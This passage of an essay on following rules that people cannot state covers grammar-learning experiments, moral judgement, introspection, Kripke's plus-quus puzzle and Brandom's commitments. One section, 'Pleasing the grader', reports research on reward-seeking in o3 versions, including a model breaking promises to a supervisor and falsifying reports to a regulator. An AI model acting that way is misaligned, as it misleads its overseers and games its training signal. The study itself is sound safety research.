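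Jonathan Knowles and Bernhard Weiss have replied that Evans's condition is too strict. Perhaps a belief becomes useful for many purposes only when its owner can put it into words, in which case the isolation of unstated knowledge is unsurprising. Waights Hickman (2020), in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, argues instead that knowledge of meaning satisfies Evans's condition. In her view, a fact can be someone's reason for doing something only if she knows it. Speakers choose and interpret words for reasons that include facts about meaning, so they must know those facts, even the ones they cannot formulate. She calls such knowledge "implicit" and reserves "tacit" for states that are inaccessible to reason.

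Her argument is persuasive about words and whole sentences. In an example from the philosopher Ernest LePore, Cinderella starts running because Arabella shouts "It's almost midnight!" This is hard to explain unless Cinderella knows what the sentence means, and she could use that knowledge in other ways, for example to mislead a prince who speaks no English. But Evans could accept this, because he thought that tacit rules produce beliefs about whole sentences. Cinderella's ability to use her knowledge of what the sentence means in many ways does not show that she can use the rules for combining its words for anything other than understanding sentences.

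Principles of reasoning fit Evans's contrast less neatly than rules of grammar do. The horse dealer's customer passes the common cause test if an injury or mistaken teaching that stopped him objecting to contradictions about horses would also stop him objecting to contradictions about birthdays. The state responsible for his objections serves all his projects, from buying horses to checking his accounts, so it is much less isolated than the plural rule. It still may not be one of his beliefs. It acts on his beliefs by making him reject some combinations of them, and he may be no better than the woman with the friend at using it to settle a bet about logic.

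*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* grants that the evidence can favour one set of rules over another, but concludes that what a speaker has "isn't any form of knowledge". She may not grasp the concepts in the rule, and she cannot justify anything by appealing to it. Whether this is right depends largely on who is supposed to have the knowledge. The philosopher Zoe Drayson points out that when a person cannot put a mental state into words, we may attribute its content either to her or to some part or system within her. It seems odd to say that the woman with the friend knows the plural rule when she could lose money betting against it, and less odd to say that the part of her mind that produces plurals contains the rule.

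Chomsky came to care little about the word "know". By 1980 he was offering "cognize" to anyone who objected to it, and he later preferred to speak of an internal state of a person's language faculty, which he called an I-language. He loses very little by this change, because his claim that speakers have one set of rules and not another is about causes, and its truth does not depend on which word he uses.

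Leibniz would have found it harder to give up the word, because he also wanted the principle of contradiction to justify the customer's conclusion. A shared cause can explain why the customer objects whenever a dealer contradicts himself. But a state that made him distrust every red-bearded dealer could also pass the common cause test, and it would give him no reason to think that the dealer was lying.

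## Experiments on people who use rules they cannot state

Psychologists can seldom apply the common cause test to healthy people, but they can teach people invented rules, so they know what the rules are. In the 1960s the American psychologist Arthur Reber began teaching people made-up grammars through examples alone and asking them afterwards what they knew. He called this kind of learning implicit.

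### Strings of letters

A grammar of this kind is a set of routes for writing strings of letters. The one below is a cut-down version of a grammar used in several later experiments. The writer begins at the start, picks any line that applies, writes its letter and moves to the next point.

| At | Write | Then go to |
|---|---|---|
| Start | M | A |
| Start | V | B |
| A | T | A |
| A | V | C |
| B | X | A |
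| C | R | B |
| C | nothing | stop |

This grammar produces MV, MTTV, VXV and MVRXV, among many others. It cannot produce MXV, because X is not an option at point A.

In his 1967 experiments, Reber had people memorise strings generated by a grammar without telling them that the strings followed rules. With practice, they memorised new sets with fewer mistakes than people who had been given random strings. In another experiment, he told people that the strings followed rules only after they had finished memorising. They then sorted new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical ones much better than chance, though they could not say what the rules were. Reber concluded that they had learned the structure of the grammar without being aware of it.

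Adults almost certainly learn something from such strings. *Exploring Variation Between Artificial Grammar Learning Experiments* (Trotter, Monaghan and colleagues, 2019) combined 78 studies with a total of 3,559 human and animal subjects. Adults scored about 1.25 standard deviations above chance, a large effect, though it may be inflated because small studies with striking results seemed more likely to have been published. However, a score above chance does not show what people learned.

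Participants might have learned only which letters can follow which. Five letters make 25 possible pairs, and the small grammar allows nine of them, so anyone who remembers those nine can reject MXV because MX is not among them. This method fails on VRXV and MVXV, which contain only permitted pairs but put one of them in the wrong place. To reject those, a person needs to know that a V at the start must be followed by X, while any later V must be followed by R or end the string.

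Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, tested this idea on 264 psychology students. In their first experiment, 59 students studied 20 grammatical strings for ten minutes, while 30 others studied a list of letter pairs from the same strings and so had no chance to learn how the pairs fitted together. Both groups then judged whether 100 whole strings were grammatical. The pairs group did slightly worse overall, but 16 of the strings began with a forbidden letter, which that group had no way of spotting. On the other 84 strings, the pairs group got 61% right and the group that had studied whole strings got 59%.

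Perruchet and Pacteau's second experiment included ungrammatical strings with a forbidden pair, like MXV, and others with a permitted pair in the wrong place, like VRXV. Each student's score was the percentage of ungrammatical strings they rightly rejected minus the percentage of grammatical strings they wrongly rejected, so guessing would give about zero. Students who had studied grammatical strings scored 19.6 on forbidden pairs and 7.0 on misplaced ones. Students who had studied random letters scored about zero on both. The 7.0 shows that students learned a little more than pairs, but much of that score came from strings that went wrong in their first two letters.

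In a third experiment, 58 students studied the strings and then rated how sure they were of having seen each of the 25 pairs. Perruchet and Pacteau used these ratings to calculate how the students would have scored on the first experiment's test if they had rejected every string containing a pair they did not recognise. The calculated score was 18.9, compared with 17.2 for the students who actually took the test. The match is a little less impressive than it looks, because the cut-off for "recognising" a pair depended partly on how many strings each simulated student would reject. The result shows that knowing the pairs would have been enough to reach the observed score, but not that the students relied on them.

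An experiment by Reber and Selma Lewis supported Reber's view. They asked people who had studied strings from a grammar to solve anagrams. The letter pairs in the solutions matched the pairs common in the grammar as a whole (a correlation of 0.72), but not the pairs common in the strings people had studied (0.04). People seemed to have learned the grammar itself and not just the examples. However, Reber and Lewis had made the anagrams from strings that people had not studied, and Perruchet and Pacteau suspected that the available letters pushed people towards pairs missing from the strings they had studied. *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge* later supported this suspicion with an experiment in which people who had studied only a list of pairs produced the same pattern of correlations.

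The best remaining argument for abstract rules is that people can sometimes apply what they have learned to strings made of different letters. Someone who has studied MTTV may accept BDDF, which has no letter pairs in common with it. But BDDF has the same overall pattern as MTTV, with a doubled letter in the middle, so remembering MTTV could be enough to accept it. *A Dual Simple Recurrent Network Model for Chunking and Abstract Processes* reviews this dispute and describes it as unresolved.

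Memory for pairs is also a set of rules. "Never put X after M" covers an unlimited number of strings, and a person could have a single internal state for it. Don Dulany and his colleagues argued in 1984 that people in these experiments learn many small, imperfect rules like this. They asked people to underline the part of a string that made it grammatical or cross out the part that made it wrong, and the marks predicted their judgements well. If Dulany and his colleagues were right, the students resembled Berko's children, who had a rule of their own that mostly agreed with the adults'.

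### A rule without any familiar pieces

An experiment can rule out memory for fragments by testing with entirely new material. Gary Marcus and colleagues did this in 1999 with seven-month-old infants, who were too young to state a rule. The infants heard two minutes of syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ti" or "ga ti ga", then new syllables in either the same pattern or the other one. Fifteen of the 16 infants in the first experiment listened longer to the unfamiliar pattern. A test sequence such as "wo fe fe" shares no syllables with "ga ti ti", so the infants seemed to have learned something like "the last two are the same".

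This became a textbook result and the most famous evidence that people abstract rules before they can talk, but that evidence is now much weaker. In *ManyBabies 3*, Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026) repeated a modified version of the study with 650 infants aged five to twelve months, in 30 laboratories. The infants looked equally long whether or not the pattern had changed, and the statistical analysis strongly favoured no effect. Thirty of the 31 samples, analysed separately, gave no evidence of rule learning. Infants might still learn a pattern without looking longer when it changes.

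### What counts as not knowing

Reber's subjects could not state the grammar, but neither could a person who had learned only pairs of letters, because she would not know the grammar. In 1994 the psychologists David Shanks and Mark St. John proposed two conditions that a test of unconscious knowledge must meet.

1. The test must ask about the information that people actually use. Asking for the routes through the grammar is pointless if they rely on pairs.
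2. It must be at least as good at detecting what they consciously know as the original task is at detecting what they know in any way. A vague "did you notice anything?" at the end of a long session will miss hunches and half-remembered pairs that could still help with sorting strings.

Perruchet and Pacteau's rating task does fairly well on both. People rate individual pairs, and they see each pair instead of having to recall it. But the task may detect too much. A student may tick "fairly sure" because RX looks familiar, even though she could not have named RX as a permitted pair a moment earlier. This is close to agreeing with a rule once a linguist has stated it, and it is debatable whether such recognition makes the knowledge explicit.

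In *Measuring unconscious knowledge*, Dienes and Scott distinguished two kinds of knowledge a person might be aware of. *Judgment knowledge* is knowledge that a particular string is right, and *structural knowledge* is knowledge of what makes it right. A native speaker who is certain that a sentence is ungrammatical but has no idea why is aware only of their judgment knowledge.

In their first experiment, 25 volunteers copied out strings from one of two grammars and then judged 58 new and old strings, twice each. Half the test strings came from each grammar, so the right answers for one group were the wrong answers for the other, and nobody could do well merely by picking strings that looked neat. After every answer, the volunteers said what it was based on:

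- a guess, no better than tossing a coin
- intuition, when they had some confidence but no idea why
- a rule that they could state if asked
- memory of a string or part of one
- something they had known before the experiment (nobody chose this).

Participants got 64% of their answers right and attributed 81% of them to guessing or intuition. Even the answers they called guesses were right more often than chance. Among the 15 participants who also attributed some answers to a rule or a memory, those answers were right 76% of the time, compared with 65% for guesses and intuitions.

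People might tick "guess" out of modesty when they have a hunch they could describe. Dienes and Scott therefore tested whether the labels marked a real difference. When people cited a rule or a memory, they were more likely to make the same mistake twice on the same string, as someone applying a faulty rule would. In a second experiment, telling people to look for rules improved the answers they based on conscious structural knowledge, and a distracting task then made those answers worse. Guesses and intuitions did not show these effects. The samples were small, but the pattern is hard to explain if the labels meant nothing.

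So people can know that a string is right without being able to say why. Dienes and Scott deliberately leave open whether the structural knowledge consists of whole strings, fragments, rules or connections like those in a neural network. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that people knew something they couldn't report, but almost no evidence that it was the grammar. Perruchet and Pacteau's results suggest that it was mostly something simpler. An experimenter could test whether people know more than this by correcting them, as in the case of Syst and List. Someone who had learned the routes and was told that point A no longer allows T should give up MTTV and VXTV together. Someone who knew only pairs of letters would have to drop MT, TT and XT one at a time.

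### Moral grammar

The case for hidden rules might be stronger in a domain people have practised for years. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls compared our sense of justice with a native speaker's sense of what is grammatical. He thought that describing either one might require principles that go far beyond those people cite in everyday life. John Mikhail, a legal scholar and philosopher, turned the comparison into a psychological theory in which people have a moral grammar. They use it to analyse an action into its causes, intentions and effects, much as they analyse a sentence, and then to classify the action as permissible or not.

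An obvious candidate for such a rule is the old doctrine of double effect, under which harm that someone intends as a means is worse than harm that they foresee as a side effect. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested whether people follow this principle and two others, and whether they can state them. They used small variations on one story:

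- Evan pulls a lever that drops a man in front of a moving boxcar. The man's body slows it and saves five people further along the track.
- Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track, away from five people. The lever also happens to drop a man onto that side track, where the boxcar hits him.
- Frank pushes the man off the footbridge with his own hands.
- Jeff could stop the man from falling, and does not.

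Evan needs the man to be hit and Dennis does not, so comparing them tests the *intention principle*. Comparing Evan with Frank tests the *contact principle*, that harming someone through physical contact is worse than harming them without it. Comparing Evan with Jeff tests the *action principle*, that causing harm is worse than allowing it.

The experiment had six pairs of stories for each principle. On a website, 332 people rated every story on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "obligatory". Their average ratings differed in the direction the principle predicts in all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in 17. The site then showed people, side by side, some of the pairs whose two stories they had rated differently, and asked them why. An answer counted as sufficient if it mentioned any difference between the stories that could account for the ratings, even if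 it wasn't the one the researchers had in mind. The table gives the results for 526 answers, some of which fell under more than one heading.

| Answer | Action | Contact | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a sufficient reason | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| Gave a reason that did not fit their own ratings | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Said they were unsure how to justify the ratings | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| Denied that there was any moral difference | 2% | 13% | 17% |
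| Blamed a slip, or added facts not in the story | 10% | 32% | 29% |

Most people could therefore state the action principle, but most could not state the intention principle. Many people could state the contact principle but disliked it once they had. One participant decided he or she had been "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing". Cushman and colleagues think these people had not originally reasoned from the principle, and worked it out only when they saw the two stories together. They admit the same could be true of the action principle. Leibniz's test of asking people to defend an inference has the same drawback, since people may work out the principle only when asked.

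In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) studied the principle of double effect with a larger group of people online. They found that participants' judgements fitted the principle with little variation by gender, age, education or religion, so it is unlikely that participants had simply learned the doctrine in a philosophy class.

But these ratings can only show that people's judgements fit a principle. The 2006 study defines a principle as a factor that consistently changes people's judgements when it varies, and explicitly assumes nothing about the mechanism. It also compares average ratings, so each of the six intention pairs could show a difference even if some people reacted to the shark story, others reacted to the boxcar story, and nobody followed one principle throughout.

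The averages also make the 32% figure hard to interpret. In four of the six intention pairs, people's two ratings differed by only about a quarter of a point on average, and individuals varied a good deal. Some people must have rated the pair in the expected direction more or less by chance, and had no reason to report when asked why. Cushman and colleagues checked whether small differences in ratings could explain the results and found that the three principles still differed. But their check compared whole pairs of stories, so it could not identify the individuals who had no stable view.

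Cushman and Young (2011) later found that the distinctions between action and omission, and between means and side effect, also affect people's non-moral judgements of an event. The distinctions seem to influence moral judgement through these non-moral judgements. People apparently see someone who acts as more of a cause than someone who stands by, and see harm used as a means as more intentional than harm that is merely foreseen. A woman who condemns Evan more than Dennis may therefore be using a moral rule she could easily state, that intentional harm is worse. The principle she cannot state is likely to be the one she uses to decide what is intentional.

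This resembles the chess program that brought its queen out early because of a general standard for aggressive moves. The judgements share a cause that is broader than the principle that describes them and is not specifically moral. An experiment could test this by changing how people think about intention in a neutral setting and checking whether their moral judgements about side effects also changed. If they did, the doctrine of double effect would summarize people's conclusions well even though it poorly describes the rule they use to reach them.

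### Julie and Mark

In an unpublished study from 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues told 30 students a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most of the students said it was wrong. When students mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the story excluded these, and many ended up saying that they could not explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding*.

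Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, cite both this study and the one about the boxcar as evidence that people cannot give a rational basis for many of their moral convictions. But the two results are different. As noted in the 2006 study, the students' judgement of Julie and Mark requires no principle more complicated than "it is wrong for a brother and sister to have sex". They could all state that principle but could not give a further reason for it. Someone who cannot say why killing is worse than letting die is dumbfounded in the same way, though she knows the rule explicitly.

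Edward Royzman and colleagues argued in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015) that the students still had reasons. Many people in their studies did not believe the story's claim that the siblings' experiment was harmless, or thought it had been reckless. Others considered a norm against incest a sufficient reason. After setting aside everyone who had either kind of reason, Royzman's team found hardly anyone left who was dumbfounded. On this view, the interviewer had simply refused to accept the students' reasons.

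The reply may go too far, because people can agree with a reason that an experimenter offers them without having used it. Cillian McHugh and colleagues (2020) therefore asked people to state their principle in their own words and checked whether they applied it to other cases. Someone who says that the siblings risked harm, for instance, should also object to other risky activities that look harmless. By this stricter standard, a fair number of those who had endorsed a reason did not have one. Dumbfounding seems to be real but less common than Haidt supposed. People state at once the only rule needed to explain the judgement, so dumbfounding is not evidence of a hidden rule.

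### Stockings and detergent

People sometimes give a wrong explanation of their own behavior rather than none. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected many examples in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, passers-by at a shop compared four pairs of nylon stockings on a table and said which was best. All four were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

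In another study, students memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Those who had memorised "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across all the word pairs, memorising a pair doubled how often students gave the associated answer, from 10% to 20%. The students tended to explain that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

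Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked to explain a judgement, people give a cause that seems plausible, much as an outsider would (and as a language model might). An experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows supported this. Women read a job applicant's file, in which details such as her looks varied between readers, and said how much each detail had influenced their opinion of her. On most questions, their reports agreed closely with the guesses of people who had never read the file, and hardly at all with the details' actual effects. The exception was the question about the applicant's intelligence, on which the women's reports were quite accurate.

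In 1978, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that the researchers had discovered each influence by comparing groups, while each participant saw only one version. A woman who read that the applicant was attractive cannot observe what she would have thought if the file had said otherwise. If she says that the applicant's looks made no difference, she is making a prediction about a case she never saw. That prediction may be wrong even if she correctly reports what she was thinking.

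Nisbett and Wilson may also have asked their shoppers about the wrong thing. They themselves suggested that shoppers look along the table from left to right and hold off choosing until the end. Ben Newell and David Shanks took up this suggestion in a 2014 review. If shoppers keep the latest pair unless an earlier one was better, they will tend to choose the one on the right, but only because they saw it last. A shopper who denies that position influenced her is then answering a question about something she did not use. Asking her about position is the same mistake as asking Reber's subjects about routes when they had learned pairs.

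Later work has also found conditions in which people describe their own thinking well. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people are much more reliable when they report their thoughts during a task than when they explain them afterwards. Adam Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people choose between options that differed in several features, and inferred from the choices how much weight each person gave each feature. People's reports of those weights were often accurate. Nisbett and Wilson's general conclusion was therefore too strong, at least for deliberate choices between things whose features people can see.

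Their narrower point, that a sincere and confident explanation may be false, has survived. In experiments on "choice blindness" by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust at an ordinary word. Some of them then condemned a blameless character whose story contained the word, and made up reasons for doing so.

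None of these mistakes requires a hidden rule. "Ocean" and "moon" probably bring "Tide" to mind by association, and a hypnotist's suggestion is not a principle that anyone reasons from. The shoppers may be an exception, since "keep the latest pair unless an earlier one was better" is a rule they could easily state. A researcher could test whether they used it by having them start at the right-hand end of the table. If they then favoured the pair on the far left, it would be worth asking whether they had waited to see every pair before choosing.

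## Inferring a rule or a commitment from behaviour

If the shoppers started at the right-hand end of the table, a researcher could tell whether they prefer the latest pair or the pair on the right. This would not rule out every other rule that fits their choices, such as keeping the latest pair only on weekdays. However many choices a researcher records, some rules that fit them all will predict different next choices.

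### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke showed that this problem arises even for addition. Suppose that Jones has done many sums, but none with a number as large as 57 in it. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that if she wants to go on using "plus" as she always has, she should answer 5. He suggests that she has been following a different rule all along, which Kripke called "quus":

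$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Every answer Jones has ever given fits this rule as well as it fits addition.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two ways in which "125" can be the correct answer to 68 + 57: as the sum of the two numbers, and as the answer that accords with what Jones meant by "plus". The sceptic accepts that the sum is 125, not 5, and disputes only whether 125 accords with what Jones meant. He allows her a perfect memory of everything she has done and thought. He wants a fact about her that makes it true that she meant plus, not quus, and that also shows why 125 is the answer she *ought* to give. Kripke considered the sceptic's suggestion crazy, but thought that if it was false, some fact must make it false.

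Jones might say that she learned a general method, such as pushing two heaps of marbles together and counting the total. The sceptic can reply that by "count" she meant something that gives 5 whenever one of the heaps had 57 or more marbles. The sceptic could reinterpret another instruction in the same way, as Wittgenstein's pupil did.

### Dispositions, simplicity and other people

A more promising answer is that Jones was already disposed to say "125" before anyone asked her. This rules out quus as Kripke first defined it. But some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she finished reading them. If quus differs from addition only for those numbers, all her dispositions fit both rules.

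The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also extend to cases that never arise. A fragile glass would break if someone dropped it on Alpha Centauri, although nobody can get it there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian answered that the glass could be exactly as it is now and still break there, whereas Jones would need a brain the size of the universe to add the enormous numbers. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean she has the makings of a world champion.

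Dispositions also include bad habits, which were a problem for Broome's account too. Smith always forgets to carry, so she says that 19 + 19 is 28. If her dispositions determine her rule, she has made no mistake. In 2020 Jared Warren proposed counting only what people reliably do in normal situations, when they are clear-headed. This excludes slips caused by drink or exhaustion, but not Smith's error if she forgets to carry even when clear-headed. According to the encyclopedia, a clear-headed person who says "125" might also mean quus and be getting it wrong. Warren could exclude this case by defining a normal situation as one in which she means plus, but that would assume what he set out to explain.

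Simplicity gives an observer good reason to expect 125. The philosopher David Lewis thought it could also help determine what Jones means. He held that some ways of going on are objectively more alike than others, and that "quadding is worse by a disjunction" because it requires one thing for small numbers and another for large ones. Nothing in Jones amounts to an intention to treat large numbers differently, so on his view she means plus. Boghossian objects that he can see no single notion of naturalness that applies both to properties such as being green and to mathematical functions.

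The greater danger for an observer is that people do not always have the simplest rule that fits their behaviour. Most of Berko's children, for example, did not have the adults' rule for plurals, although it fitted their answers "wugs" and "glasses".

Kripke's answer, which he offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, was to ask when other people are entitled to say that Jones means plus, rather than to look for a fact about Jones alone. They may say it if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on easy sums, and if her mistakes look like ordinary slips. This way of talking is useful because a customer who wants five apples needs to know which grocers will count as she does.

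The encyclopedia discusses one difficulty with this account, which is that it gives people a rule about when to say "Jones means plus". If there are no facts about whether anyone is following a rule, there is no fact about whether people are following this one. The account also does little to explain how Jones gets her answers. Her neighbours would accept her as an adder even if she had memorised every sum they ever asked her, as List memorised its 125 pronunciations.

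### What internal causes can settle

The common cause test does better against the original version of quus. Suppose Jones adds in columns and carries. To answer 5 to 68 + 57, she would also need a part that checks whether either number is 57 or more, and damaging that part would make her answer 125. If she has no such part, she is not following quus, however well it fits her past answers. Lewis's remark that nothing in Jones singles out large numbers seems most convincing when read as a claim about what is inside her.

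The test cannot rule out a version of quus that differs from addition only at numbers Jones could never reach, because nothing inside her would ever behave differently. This hardly matters for explaining her reasoning, because the two descriptions predict the same answers, the same effects of injury and the same response to lessons in every case that could arise.

The test does not account for correctness. If a single internal state makes Smith skip the carrying in every sum, she has tacit knowledge of the rule "add the columns and never carry". That rule explains why she says 19 + 19 is 28, but not why a customer who pays her bill is entitled to object that it is 38.

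### What a person is committed to

The customer's objection is fair because Smith committed herself to giving the sum when she offered to add up the bill. The American philosopher Robert Brandom built a theory of language around commitments of this kind. In *Action Norms and Practical Reasoning*, he describes conversation as a form of scorekeeping, in which people keep track of what they and everyone else are committed and entitled to, and a remark matters because of how it changes that score.

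Brandom distinguishes the commitments a person acknowledges from those that follow from what they have said or done. The essay *The Space of Reasons* gives the example of a coin. I can choose whether to claim that the coin is copper, but if I do, what else I have committed myself to depends on people I recognise as experts on metals. Copper melts at about 1,085°C, so I am committed to the coin's melting at that temperature even if I have never heard the figure. Houlgate (2013) quotes Brandom's more general statement, which he credits to Hegel, that the content of a commitment is "secured by the attitudes of others".

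Following Kant, Brandom treats actions like judgements. Both apply concepts, which are rules that determine what a person has made herself responsible for. An invented case shows how someone can become responsible for a principle she does not have in any psychological sense.

1. On Saturday a teacher, Ana, refuses to accept Tom's essay. She tells him that the deadline was Friday.
2. This reason applies equally to anyone else's essay. She is now committed to the principle that essays handed in after Friday are too late.
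3. An hour later Lucy hands in her essay, and Ana takes it without a second thought.
4. Tom complains. Ana has to refuse Lucy's essay, accept his, or point to a relevant difference, for example that Lucy has been in hospital.

Suppose Ana really refused Tom's essay because he had been rude to her that week. She has never thought about late essays in general, and no internal state makes her refuse them, so she has neither explicit nor tacit knowledge of the principle. Tom's complaint is still fair, and saying that she had never thought of it as a rule would be a poor defence.

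If Ana had refused the essay without a word, Tom would have had much less to hold her to. Her refusal would have fitted "no late essays", "no essays from Tom" and "no essays on a Saturday" equally well. The reason she gave narrowed the possibilities but left open whether an essay that arrives at one minute past midnight is late. The same uncertainty arises when we choose among possible hidden premises in an argument.

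The distinction clarifies what Leibniz's argument about the horse dealer shows. By accusing the dealer of self-contradiction, the customer commits himself to the principle that the same thing cannot both be and not be. If the customer later contradicts himself about a ship, the dealer can fairly hold him to that principle, whatever prompted the accusation.

A person can also have a rule without acknowledging any commitment to it. A manager may reject every applicant from one part of town without noticing the pattern. He might pass the common cause test for a rule he would sincerely condemn if someone described it to him.

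Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, doubts that Brandom has explained what a commitment is. Brandom compares commitments with obligations, and Laurier argues that this comparison cannot be right. He would instead describe inference in terms of people's acknowledgements of commitments. An advantage of this proposal is that acknowledgements are things people do, but it makes Tom's complaint harder to explain, since Ana has not yet acknowledged that the deadline applies to Lucy.

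A further problem is that the people Brandom relies on can be wrong. If every expert had the melting point of copper wrong by fifty degrees, my claim about the coin would still seem to commit me to the true figure. Kripke's sceptic could also ask which rule Ana's class is holding her to. The class has considered only a few essays, so its attitudes cover a limited number of cases, as Jones's past sums do.

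### Signs of more than conformity

Commitments can therefore be a poor guide to what is going on in a person's mind, but how people treat their commitments is often informative. Suppose six-year-old Mia always divides sweets equally with her brother. She may be copying her mother or avoiding a scolding, or she may be guided by a rule about equal shares that she has never put into words.

If Mia also divided marbles and turns on a swing equally, without anyone having taught her to, that would count in favour of the rule. Extending the pattern to new cases, as Berko's adults did with "gutches", would suggest that she has not just memorised what to do with sweets.

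Mia's response to her own lapses is better evidence than her complaints that her brother had the bigger share. If she finds that she has one sweet too many and gives it back when nobody is watching, fear of a scolding is a less likely explanation. Giving it back also helps to exclude a rival rule, "nobody gets more than me", which fits all those complaints.

Mia might also criticise other people's lapses, for example when an uncle gives one cousin more than another. She has nothing to gain by objecting, and she treats what the uncle did as wrong, not merely unusual. By objecting, she also takes on a commitment, since the cousins can now hold her to the same standard.

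Finally, her mother might ask whether a sick child and a healthy one should get the same amount of medicine. Suppose Mia says no and from then on asks who needs something before she divides it. If the change also affects how she shares out blankets and plasters, a single state probably underlies all these decisions, just as one state underlay all of Syst's strings with a B. If she makes an exception only for medicine, she may have a set of separate habits.

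None of these signs is conclusive. A thermostat corrects departures from 20 degrees, and hypocrites criticise others for breaking rules they do not follow themselves. A child may change her mind about medicine only to please her mother. The signs are more convincing together, because one rule would explain them all, whereas without it each needs its own explanation. Even then, they support the rule only against rivals that differ from it in some observed case.

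### Pleasing the grader

Neural network researchers can create such cases deliberately. Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that does what its developers want and one that does whatever the grader rewards will behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

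In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these two rules in versions of OpenAI's language model o3. They took four versions from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and fine-tuned copies of each on thousands of invented articles, memos and academic papers about what different parties prefer.

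In one copy's documents, for instance, OpenAI's grader rewarded single quotation marks in computer code, while users preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. (Either kind of quotation mark works equally well in Python, the programming language used.) If $R$ is the proportion of programs with single quotation marks, the grader gap is

$$R(\text{grader: single, users: double}) - R(\text{grader: double, users: single}).$$

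A model that followed the grader would have a positive gap, one that followed users a negative gap, and one that ignored both a gap of about zero. A longer account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, explains why the documents had to describe two parties who disagreed. Højmark and colleagues first tried describing one party at a time, using models they had trained to please a particular party. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. Its behaviour changed about as much as if the documents had described the leadership's own wishes.

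The documents never showed a model acting on anyone's preferences, so the copies had no such behaviour to imitate. Højmark and colleagues also left the preferences out of each task's instructions, because a model might disbelieve them or treat them as a test.

They measured three choices of coding style in 14 sets of tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the documents set the grader against the users, OpenAI's leadership or the invented European law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of these other parties against each other. The increase was clear in short programming problems but mixed in two of the four main sets of tasks.

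Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap in percentage points |
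|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading that the grader rewarded finishing, so the documents mainly had an effect when they described a grader that rewarded honesty. The late version also had a much larger gap than the early one in a second task, where it had to decide whether to falsify reports to a regulator.

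To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please users, the grader or the leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified which party each copy favoured. On the three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that copy. Their explanation is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader, but the result makes the method look less reliable. Better evidence came from a version of the same model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. Its average gap for one style choice was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

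These results are good evidence that information about the grader helped cause the late version's behaviour in many different tasks. They are weaker evidence that the late version had one general rule, "do what the grader rewards". A narrower rule about programming tasks that resemble its training would explain much the same results, and the experiments did not include long projects or ordinary conversation. The fine-tuning may also have changed more than the model's information about the grader, and Højmark and colleagues did not compare the original and fine-tuned models broadly enough to rule this out. They studied a single training run, so other runs might differ.

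### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law

Astronomy provides a famous pair of rules that agree on ordinary cases. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained this by a force between the sun, of mass $m_1$, and a planet of mass $m_2$ at distance $r$:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

Anyone who knows either Kepler's ellipses or Newton's law of gravity can predict where a planet will go next, but only Newton's law covers falling apples and tides.

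Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had acquired Newton's law. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, using only the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. The network had 109 million weights, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in systems that were not in its training data.

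Next, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to output the force on a planet instead of its position. If it already relied on Newton's law, it should need only a few examples, because force follows from the masses and the distance. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits in our solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

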